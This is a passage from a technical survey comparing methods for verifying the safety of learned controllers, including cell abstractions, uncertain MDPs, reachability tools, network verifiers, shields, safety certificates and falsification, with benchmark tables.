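Another tool, SySCoRe, got a much better result for the seven-variable building model by first reducing it to two variables. It then used nine million cells and took 71 seconds. Its bounds account for the difference between the full and reduced models. For the best starting state, it guaranteed a success probability of 0.973 over six steps and 0.954 over the longest horizon tested. The two tools may not have used the same equations, but the result suggests that removing variables can help far more than refining every variable equally. Reduction works when a few combinations of variables determine almost everything the property depends on.

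A coarse grid can also fail in a simpler way, as it did for a vehicle with seven variables. IntervalMDP.jl took about 5 hours to build a model with 157,500 cells and another 25 hours to compute a controller. No cell fitted entirely inside the target, so the model had no cell in which success was certain, and the guaranteed probability of reaching the target was zero for any controller.

### Reachable cells and uneven clusters

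A verifier can save work by building only the cells it reaches from the initial set. Jin and colleagues verified a seven-variable platoon this way with fewer than 10,000 boxes. If runs use a tenth of each variable's range, a grid with 100 intervals per variable has 10ⁿ reachable cells in n dimensions. Building only these cells reduces the count from 10⁸ to 10,000 in four dimensions, but still leaves 10¹² in twelve.

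Uneven clusters are small only where precision matters. Peper and colleagues tested this by starting with a uniform grid and splitting cells along spurious paths. With boxes for the edges, they obtained these results:

| System | Clusters before | Clusters after | Build time | Share verified before | Share verified after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 10,000 | About 11,500 | 113 minutes | 93.1% | 94.5% |
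| Mountain Car | 400 | About 6,500 | 77 minutes | 8.1% | 43.0% |
| Vehicle | 8,000 | About 15,000 | 34 minutes | 9.4% | 4.5% |

The improvement for Mountain Car is large, but the uniform grid with 10,000 cells took less than a second to build, and 83.6% of its cells were verified. Splitting used about a third fewer clusters, but it took far longer and was much less precise. The comparison is not exact because the percentages are based on the number of clusters, not the volume they cover.

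This way of counting may also explain why the vehicle's share fell, since splitting a large unverified cluster into many small ones lowers the share even if the verified region stays the same size. With polyhedra, the vehicle's share barely changed, from 9.4% to 9.3%. Peper and colleagues attribute the lack of progress to self-loops, which remained in about 15% of the vehicle's clusters after splitting. Proving that runs leave those clusters might therefore help more than splitting further.

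### Tighter models of uncertainty

Precision can sometimes improve without more cells. When a system has random disturbances, the probability of each move varies between states in a cluster. An uncertain Markov decision process (uncertain MDP) stores a set of possible probability distributions for each cluster and action. The set must include the true distribution for every state in the cluster, but it may also include impossible ones, which widen the bounds.

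An interval MDP, a common type of model, gives each edge an interval of probabilities, as does the model that Bacci and Parker built for randomized controllers. To calculate the intervals, a verifier can divide the disturbance into parts with known probabilities and find where each part can take the states in the cluster. The lower bound on the probability of reaching a cell is the total probability of the parts that always lead into it, and the upper bound is the total probability of the parts that might.

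Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, use an example to illustrate what these intervals leave out. It has six cells and a disturbance split into five equally likely parts. Part 1 leads to cell 1 or 2, part 2 to cell 2 or 3, and so on to part 5, which leads to cell 5 or 6. No part always leads to a single cell, so every lower probability is zero. The upper probabilities are 1/5 for cells 1 and 6 and 2/5 for the others.

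Suppose cells 5 and 6 are unsafe. Part 5 always leads to one of them and part 4 might, so the probability of failure is between 1/5 and 2/5. The interval MDP allows any probability from 0 to 3/5. The lower bound is 0 because the MDP allows probabilities of 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5 for cells 1, 2 and 3, even though part 5 cannot lead to any of those cells.

Adding bounds for groups of cells excludes some of these distributions. If the groups are the separate pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6, the model must give cells 5 and 6 a combined probability of at least 1/5. But it can still give cells 4 and 5 zero probability, although part 4 always leads to one of them. Overlapping groups, such as 4–5 and 5–6, exclude this case too. However, the verifier then has to solve a linear program for each cluster and action, and the engineer has to choose the groups.

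A set-valued MDP uses the parts of the disturbance directly. It gives each part its exact probability and assumes the worst cell among those that the part can reach. For a fixed controller, the bound on failure within k steps from a cluster C without unsafe states is:

Bₖ(C) = Σ_c p(c) · max_{D ∈ Q(C,c)} Bₖ₋₁(D)

Here p(c) is the probability of part c, and Q(C, c) is the set of cells that part c can reach from C. In the example, this gives a one-step bound of 2/5, the smallest bound that the five parts allow. The calculation does not need a linear program.

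Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same cells and parts, a set-valued MDP never allows more distributions than a model with interval bounds on groups, however the groups are chosen. But the set-valued MDP can use more memory because it stores a list of cells for every combination of cluster, action and part. In n dimensions, each list can easily contain 2ⁿ cells.

### When finer cells do not tighten the bounds

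Gracia and Lahijanian (2026), in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, prove that the bounds from interval MDPs built from reachable sets as described above need not converge to the true probability as the cells shrink. Their result concerns uniform grids and systems in which a step can make some set of states wider. The proof uses a specific system and a starting state whose bounds remain 0 and 1 however fine the grid is.

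A one-variable system shows how this can happen. Let x′ = 2x + w, where w is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and let any next state of 0.5 or more be unsafe. Divide both x and w into intervals of width h = 0.1. For x in the cell from 0 to 0.1, the true probability of failure in one step is 0.5 + 2x, which ranges from 0.5 to 0.7.

Doubling the cell gives a range of width 0.2, and each part of the disturbance adds 0.1. The next states for one part therefore span three cells, so the lower probability of every cell is zero. Most cells can be reached under three parts, so their upper probability is 0.3, about three times the true value. The five safe cells have upper probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2. The model therefore allows all the probability to fall in safe cells. It also allows all of it to fall in unsafe cells, so the bounds on the probability of failure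 are 0 and 1.

With h = 0.01, each part still spans three cells, and the upper probabilities of the safe cells add up to 1.47. The bounds remain 0 and 1, and smaller cells give the same result. A set-valued MDP gives bounds of 0.5 and 0.7 when h = 0.1, and bounds of 0.5 and 0.52 when h = 0.01. Only the parts whose three cells straddle the limit at 0.5 are uncertain, and their total probability shrinks as h does.

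The problem comes from how the verifier calculates the intervals, not from the use of intervals. In this example, most successor cells have a probability of exactly h from every state in the starting cell, so a direct calculation would give nearly exact intervals. Gracia and Lahijanian also limit their claim to the particular construction, and note that methods with the tightest possible intervals do converge. Such methods usually require simple disturbances or linear dynamics. Gracia and Lahijanian did not prove the negative result for uneven grids, but they expect it to hold there because reachable sets would still overlap several cells.

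The bounds from set-valued MDPs provably converge for properties over a limited number of steps. Only the safe region needs small cells, because a single cluster can represent everything outside it. In a temperature-control test with one variable and 20 steps, the gap between the set-valued bounds fell to at most 2 percentage points after eight rounds of refinement, while the interval bounds did not improve.

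The convergence proof assumes that the disturbance gives the next state a bounded probability density, so it does not cover deterministic systems. It also assumes that, for each action, nearby states have nearby successors. This second assumption fails if the verifier treats the closed loop as a single system and the fixed controller switches abruptly between left and right pushes.

Even when the assumptions hold, convergence does not limit the number of cells needed for a useful answer. The temperature test used 1,280 cells for its single variable and 256 parts for the disturbance. With 1,280 intervals per variable, a four-dimensional system would have about 2.7 × 10¹² cells.

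## Comparison with other ways to verify learned controllers

Several methods avoid dividing the state space into cells, which takes too much computation as the number of variables grows. They differ in what information about the system they require, what they prove and how long the guarantee holds, what they return when a check fails, and what makes them computationally demanding.

### Following one set of states through time

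Closed-loop reachability tools start with the whole set of initial states and compute a set that contains every possible next state. They then repeat this from each new set. If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe set, the system is safe for the number of steps computed. The tools need the equations of motion and the network's weights. They don't analyze states far from any run, but an overestimate at one step carries over into all later steps.

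The tools differ mainly in how they describe the sets. Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, use star sets. A star set has a centre c, some vectors v₁ to vₘ, and linear inequalities that limit the multipliers α:

s = c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ, with Aα ≤ b

Applying a network layer's weights changes the star's centre and vectors but not its inequalities. A ReLU node may then split the star in two. In one part the node's input is at least zero and passes through unchanged, and in the other the input is negative and the output is zero.

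The state and the action share the same multipliers, so a star set records which action belongs to which state. In the earlier braking cart example, a star set gives the true range of next velocities, −0.8 to 0.2, instead of the wider range from interval arithmetic.

The number of stars can grow at every step, which slows the exact calculation. A faster version replaces all the stars with a single box after each step. Tran and colleagues tested both versions on an emergency brake trained by deep reinforcement learning, for a car that starts about 97 metres from an obstacle at about 25 metres per second. Computing 50 steps took 831 seconds with the exact version and 104 seconds with the faster one, and the resulting sets were almost identical. Polyhedra and intervals that lacked the shared multipliers became useless after two steps.

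The proof shows that for 60 steps, or four seconds, the car always has enough time left to avoid a collision by braking fully. In a simulated run from almost the same conditions, the car took 8.5 seconds to stop.

If a set might overlap the unsafe region, the algorithm returns "uncertain" and gives no counterexample. Tran and colleagues looked for the highest safe starting speed by raising the speed until the result became uncertain. For distances of 90 to 100 metres, they reached 26 metres per second. They estimate that full braking from that speed takes only about 27 metres. An "uncertain" result doesn't show whether the learned controller brakes too gently at higher speeds or the sets are too large.

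### Smooth networks and unlimited time

Many controllers use a smooth function such as tanh instead of ReLU. According to *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2023), the tool Verisig turns such a network into a hybrid system. This is possible because tanh solves the differential equation y′ = 1 − y², so one tool can analyse both the network and the physical system it controls. ReachNN\* instead approximates the network with a polynomial and adds a bound on the approximation error.

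Verisig 2.0 describes its sets with Taylor models, each a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the error. For example, sin θ equals θ − θ³/6 with an error of less than 0.000003 for angles up to 0.2 radians. The polynomial records how a later state depends on the initial one, much as the multipliers do in a star set. The error intervals still accumulate, and they can grow quickly if the network has large weights.

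These tools normally give a proof for a limited number of steps. The method of Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker can prove safety for unlimited time, because it stops once a new set lies inside the earlier ones. It uses template polyhedra, whose faces have directions d₁ to dₖ fixed in advance:

dᵢ · s ≤ hᵢ for every i

To enclose a set in a template polyhedron, the verifier finds the smallest possible bound hᵢ for each direction. It is easy to check whether one template polyhedron lies inside another, because it does if none of its bounds is larger than the other's bound in the same direction.

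The choice of directions can decide whether a proof succeeds. Suppose a car is between 0 and 10 metres along a road and another car is always 20 metres ahead. A rectangle bounds the two positions separately, so it allows any gap from 10 to 30 metres. An octagon also bounds their sum and difference, so it keeps the gap at exactly 20 metres. *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021) compares rectangles, octagons and custom templates. For controllers that act at random, it also uses templates to split clusters, and reports that more directions lead to fewer clusters.

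A cluster graph on a bounded region has finitely many clusters, so the search always ends. An analysis with template polyhedra may never end, even when the controller is safe, because it can keep producing new sets that don't fit inside the earlier ones.

### Cells against reachability tools

Jin and colleagues compared their policy-extraction method with ReachNN\* in 2022. For each system, the property was that the controller eventually reaches a target. B1 and B2 are the two-variable systems that also appear in the tests of Trainify. The networks had two hidden layers, and the times are in seconds:

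| System | Nodes per layer | Cells | ReachNN\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 20 | 389 | Unknown |
| B1 | 100 | 401 | Unknown |
| B2 | 20 | 91 | 22 |
| B2 | 100 | 96 | 105 |
| Mountain Car | 16 | 2,567 | Unknown |
| Mountain Car | 200 | 2,574 | Unknown |

The cell-based method's running times barely depend on the network, because the method only samples the network's actions. On B2, a larger network made ReachNN\* almost five times slower. The cells for B1 were only 0.001 wide in each variable, which helps explain why a system with two variables took more than six minutes.

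ReachNN\* analysed the neural network, while the cell method analysed the extracted controller, which has one action per cell. An "unknown" result does not mean the network fails. The table therefore shows that extraction can produce a controller that is easier to verify, but not that cells are better for verifying a given network.

Reachability analysis is not limited to what ReachNN\* can verify. In the comparison with Trainify, Verisig 2.0 proved that Mountain Car networks of the same two sizes reach the hilltop, although those networks came from separate training runs.

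### Linear controllers on clusters

Tian and colleagues combine clusters with reachability analysis. They divide the states into boxes, but instead of a constant action, each box gets a linear formula:

a = b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

During training, a neural network receives the bounds of the current box and outputs the coefficients b and c₁ to cₙ. The formula then computes the action from the exact state. After training, an engineer can run the network once per box, write down the formulas and discard the network. In one example with two variables and four boxes, the whole controller is four formulas.

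Their tool, LinCon, passes these formulas to Flow\*, an existing reachability tool. The boxes determine which formula applies, and Flow\* tracks the reachable set through them without approximating a network. LinCon does not build a cluster graph and, like other reachability tools, covers only a limited period.

A linear formula can replace many constant actions. To reach the required reward on cart-pole, Tian and colleagues needed 254 boxes with constant actions but only 16 with linear formulas. For a quadrotor with 12 variables, linear formulas reduced the number of boxes from 412 to one. In the four tasks for which they report times, training took 6% to 30% longer than it did for ordinary networks.

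They compared LinCon with Verisig 2.0 and with Polar, which combines Taylor models with the type of polynomial that ReachNN\* uses. These are some of the results, in seconds:

| System | Variables | Network | LinCon | Polar | Verisig 2.0, one core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B4 | 3 | ReLU, 2 layers of 20 | 1.43 | 2 | Not supported |
| B1 | 2 | tanh, 3 layers of 100 | 2.28 | 125 | 413 |
| B5 | 3 | tanh, 4 layers of 200 | 3.29 | 157 | 1,443 |
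| Tora | 4 | tanh, 4 layers of 100 | 1.75 | Not finished | Not finished |
| Cart-pole | 4 | tanh, 3 layers of 64 | 151 | Not finished | Not finished |
| Quadrotor | 12 | tanh, 3 layers of 64 | 1,054 | Not finished | Not finished |

LinCon verified all 26 cases and Polar verified 20. Verisig verified 9 of the 14 cases it supports, which use tanh or sigmoid-type networks. LinCon was up to 439 times faster than Verisig running on one core, and up to 58 times faster than Verisig running on 20 cores. The paper's text gives 47.7 times as the largest speedup over Polar, but its results for B1 include a speedup of 54.8 times.

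The most striking result is for the quadrotor, which LinCon followed for 15 steps while the other tools ran out of time after two. But if a single box is enough, the controller is just one linear formula for each of its three outputs, which is much easier to analyse than three layers of 64 nodes. As with policy extraction, the controllers being compared were trained separately. The comparison gives a good reason to train a simpler controller when one performs well enough, but it does not help an engineer who has to verify an existing network.

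### Decision trees

The method of Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama trains a decision tree to imitate an existing network. The network first controls the system while the algorithm records each state and the network's action. The algorithm trains a tree on these examples and then lets the tree control the system. The tree makes mistakes that lead to new states, so the algorithm records what the network would have done there and trains another tree on the enlarged data. Training gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward.

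If each branch of the decision tree tests one variable against a threshold, every leaf is a box of states with a constant action. The leaves are therefore clusters of uneven size, large where the action stays the same and small near a switching boundary. If the equations of motion are linear, the closed loop is linear within each leaf, and a solver has no ReLU nodes to handle. An engineer still needs a separate method to check the tree's behavior over time, and that method determines how long a period the proof covers.

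Tian and colleagues object that an extracted controller isn't guaranteed to match the network, so a result about the controller is only approximately right for the network. An engineer can avoid this problem by deploying the extracted decision tree instead of the network. Trees are less suitable for actions that vary continuously, because they need many leaves to approximate a sloping function.

### Network verifiers

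A network verifier takes a network's weights, a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. It does not need the equations of motion. Landers and Doryab distinguish exact methods, which encode the network as constraints for a solver, from faster methods that over-approximate its outputs.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, is an exact tool. It searches the region for an input that produces a forbidden output, and either finds one or proves that none exists.

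The tool α,β-CROWN starts with an over-approximation. For a ReLU node whose input z may be positive or negative, the output is at least αz for any α between 0 and 1. The tool adjusts these slopes to tighten its bounds on the network's output. If the bounds exclude every forbidden output, the region is safe. Otherwise, it splits the problem, for instance by handling a node's positive and negative cases separately, and computes new bounds for each part. With enough splits, this search can also be complete.

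Marzari and colleagues compared network verifiers in July 2026 on controllers for tasks that included cart-pole and landing a spacecraft. The verifiers checked whether small sensor errors could change the controller's chosen action. Tools that propagate bounds outperformed exact solvers as the number of checks grew, and α,β-CROWN was among those that scaled best.

These checks cover a single decision. Connecting t copies of the network extends them to t steps, but the worst-case computation is exponential, as described earlier. In Vinzent and Hoffmann's tests on discrete systems, checking longer and longer runs found failures but never proved a controller safe, whereas predicate abstraction did prove some safe.

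Some newer tools list the regions of inputs where a network chooses a forbidden action. Computing an exact list took 6,352 seconds for a system that helps aircraft avoid each other by climbing or descending. PREMAP, an approximate tool, covered 90.8% of the unsafe inputs in 12.8 seconds. RF-ProVe, which uses sampling, covered 90.5% in 0.3 seconds but wrongly included some safe inputs. An incomplete list cannot prove that the remaining inputs are safe, but it can show an engineer where to retrain or override the controller.

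### Shields that run only where needed

A shield checks each action while the system is running and replaces any action that would break the safety property. The guarantee covers the controller and the shield together. The designer needs a model of what each action does, and a safe action must be available whenever the shield has to replace one. The replacement is safe but may perform poorly.

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured how much time shielding adds in Particle World, where an agent moves around obstacles in two dimensions. Episodes took 31 to 40 times as long with a shield that checked every action as without one, although the shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions.

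They therefore looked for regions where the controller needs no shield. A sampling tool, ε-ProVe, first divides the inputs into regions that seem safe and regions that contain failures. Marabou then checks every region that seems safe, and any region where it finds a failure counts as unsafe. This left about 60,000 unsafe regions on average, and checking whether the current state lies in any of them would itself take too long, so a hierarchical clustering algorithm merges them into fewer, larger regions. The shield runs only inside these.

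Merged regions may contain safe states, so the shield may sometimes run unnecessarily. But the merged regions still cover every unsafe region, so poor clusters cannot make the controller unsafe. Clusters formed before verification need more care, because the proof depends on the edges between them.

In Particle World, the shield now ran for 29% to 45% of the decisions. This was a large improvement, but episodes still took 13 to 22 times as long as without a shield. These figures also depend on the shield, which had to check 1,000 logical formulas. Verification took about two hours per controller on a computing cluster with 160 processors.

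In the second task, a robot drove to a target without a map. The full shield made episodes 4.4 to 4.8 times as long, compared with 1.5 to 3.6 times for the selective shield. Corsi and colleagues skipped the Marabou step in this task to save time, so the regions without a shield are only probably safe.

### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A certificate proves safety with a single function instead of a graph. A barrier certificate B assigns a number to every state and satisfies three conditions:

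- B(s) < 0 for every initial state s.
- B(s) ≥ 0 for every unsafe state s.
- If B(s) < 0, then B(F(s)) < 0, where F(s) is the next state.

The states where B is negative therefore form an invariant, so the proof covers unlimited time.

In the one-variable system that illustrated refinement, runs start between 4 and 4.5, and any x of 8 or more is unsafe. The function B(x) = x − 6 is a barrier certificate because it is negative at every start and positive at every unsafe state, and every x below 6 moves to another x below 6. This proves the system safe, which repeatedly halving the clusters never does.

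A finished cluster proof is a barrier certificate whose function can be −1 on every cluster that the search reached and 1 everywhere else. Other barrier certificates can describe their boundary with a short formula, which may be much smaller than a list of cells.

A Lyapunov function V shows that a system settles at a resting point. It is zero at that point and positive elsewhere, and it decreases at every step. Any set of the form V(s) ≤ c is then an invariant. The two-variable system of Peper and colleagues, which rotates and shrinks at each step, has a simple Lyapunov function. With a and b as the distances from the resting point, V = a² + b² gives:

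V′ = (0.8a − 0.3b)² + (0.3a + 0.8b)² = 0.73 · (a² + b²) = 0.73V

So V falls by 27% at each step, and every circle around the resting point is an invariant. This proves safety for all time if some circle contains all the starting states and excludes the unsafe ones. By contrast, boxes redrawn at every step kept growing for the same system.

The function can be hard to find, and failing to find one does not show that the system is unsafe. If a neural network represents the function, a verifier also has to prove that the conditions hold for every state, which brings back the computational burden of analysing networks.

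### Hamilton-Jacobi certificates

Hamilton-Jacobi analysis defines a certificate in terms of the best possible control. Let h(s) be positive when s is unsafe. The value V(s) is the largest value h reaches on a run from s when the controls keep that maximum as low as possible. The states with V(s) ≤ 0 are exactly those from which some choice of actions avoids failure forever. Computing V exactly usually requires a grid, so it becomes impractical in high dimensions for the same reason a cluster graph does.

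In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) train a small network to represent V for a fixed backup controller. A valid network must not classify any unsafe state as safe, and every state it classifies as safe must lead to another state it classifies as safe. These requirements, plus the requirement that the system start in that safe region, are the three barrier conditions, except that the boundary V = 0 counts as safe.

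An earlier method looks for individual states that violate the conditions during training and corrects the network there. Clement and colleagues look for whole regions instead. They sample states, train many decision trees to predict which ones violate the conditions, and collect boxes where the trees agree. They then draw states from these boxes and retrain the network on the real violations. Once they stop finding violations, an exact solver checks the conditions for all states. The boxes only guide training, so an inaccurate box cannot invalidate the final proof.

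The table gives averages over three runs. "Region" is the share of the states that are safe under the backup controller that the certificate includes, estimated from simulations of 100 steps:

| System | Variables | Region, single states | Region, boxes | Time, single states | Time, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
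| Model racing car | 4 | Timed out | 61.6% | Timed out | 1,729 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

The abstract reports larger certified regions on all the benchmarks, but the region for cart-pole was slightly smaller. Clement and colleagues attribute this to the region's curved boundaries, which boxes fit poorly. The differences for the pendulum and the unicycle were also small compared with the variation between runs, but the robot arm shows a clear improvement.

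The average time was lower in every task, but the times for single states varied greatly. For the unicycle and the robot arm, the standard deviations of these times are larger than three runs with a 150-minute limit could produce, so either the stated limit did not apply to whole runs or the figures contain an error.

The proofs concern a hand-designed backup controller and a neural network that approximates the equations of motion. A shield protects another controller by predicting the next state and switching to the backup if that state is outside the certified region. The combination stays safe indefinitely if the system starts inside the region and the approximation is exact there.

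Clement and colleagues tested this shield on the model racing car in a realistic simulator. The main controller crashed in all five runs and the backup alone crashed in four, but there were no crashes with the shield. The proof does not cover these runs, because the simulator included a steering delay and disturbances, while in the verified model the free space on each side of the car is assumed to stay constant. Five safe runs show with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below about 45%. The shield also avoided six obstacles on a real track.

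### Falsification

Falsification needs only a simulator or the system itself. The search gives each run a score, such as the smallest value of 12 − |θ| in cart-pole, which measures how close the pole came to its limit. It then tries new starting states and disturbances similar to those that scored lowest. A negative score means the pole exceeded the limit, and the engineer can replay that run.

A search that finds no failures does not prove that the controller is safe. The time it needs depends on how long each simulation takes and how rare failures are, not directly on the size of the network. STARLA and the method of Le and colleagues use sampled clusters to direct such a search.

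Falsification can also settle cases that a sound verifier leaves open, as simulations did for the two B2 controllers in the comparison with Trainify.

Random tests can easily miss failures. The five best Particle World controllers of Corsi and colleagues each had no collisions in 100 random trials, but Marabou found inputs for which each chose an unsafe action. In a later experiment without the shield, the controllers had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62%. If these are rates per episode, a controller with a 0.33% collision rate has about a 72% chance of passing 100 trials. A weakness of Marabou's results is that the inputs it finds may never occur in a run.

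### Choosing a method

Marzari and colleagues recommend exact solvers for finding concrete errors in single decisions, faster relaxation-based tools for checking many regions, and closed-loop methods or certificates for verifying safety over long runs. They report that closed-loop verification has no standardized benchmarks, which makes it hard to rank the methods.

The existing measurements do not provide such a ranking. Jin, Tian and their colleagues gave each tool a different controller. Clement and colleagues compared two ways of training the same kind of certificate, and Corsi and colleagues compared two ways of running a shield. Neither of these last two groups compared its methods with a cluster graph.

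| Method | What it must know | What it proves, and for how long | What a failed check returns | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster graph with conservative transitions | Equations of motion and the possible actions in each cluster | Safety for unlimited time if the search finishes | A failure path, which may be spurious | Number of clusters, which grows exponentially with the number of variables on a uniform grid |
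| Cluster graph with sampled transitions | Recorded runs or a simulator | No proof, but sometimes a statistical bound, usually for the length of the recorded runs | A failure path, which may join pieces of different runs | Number of runs needed to observe rare moves |
| Star sets and Verisig | Equations of motion and network weights | Safety for a fixed number of steps | "Uncertain" or "unknown" | Network size, number of steps and growing overestimates |
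| Template polyhedra | Equations of motion and network weights | Safety for unlimited time if a new set fits inside earlier ones | No definite answer | Number of sets and of directions |
| Network verifier, one decision | Network weights and a region of inputs | No forbidden action in that region | An input with a forbidden action, which a run may never reach | Number of undecided ReLU nodes |
| Network verifier, t copies | Equations of motion and network weights | Safety for t steps | A run of the modelled system | Exponential growth with t in the worst case |
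| Barrier, Lyapunov or Hamilton-Jacobi certificate | Equations of motion or a verified approximation | Safety for unlimited time from the certified region | A state that breaks a condition, but no verdict on the controller | Finding the function and checking it everywhere |
| Shield | Effects of each action and a safe alternative | Safety of the controller and shield together while both run | A replacement action | Computation at each decision |
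| Falsification | A simulator or the system itself | Nothing | A failing run if it finds one | Simulation time and rarity of failures |
| Decision-tree extraction | A network to imitate, and equations of motion for the proof | Safety of the tree, for as long as the chosen checker covers | Depends on the checker | Size of the tree and the chosen checker |
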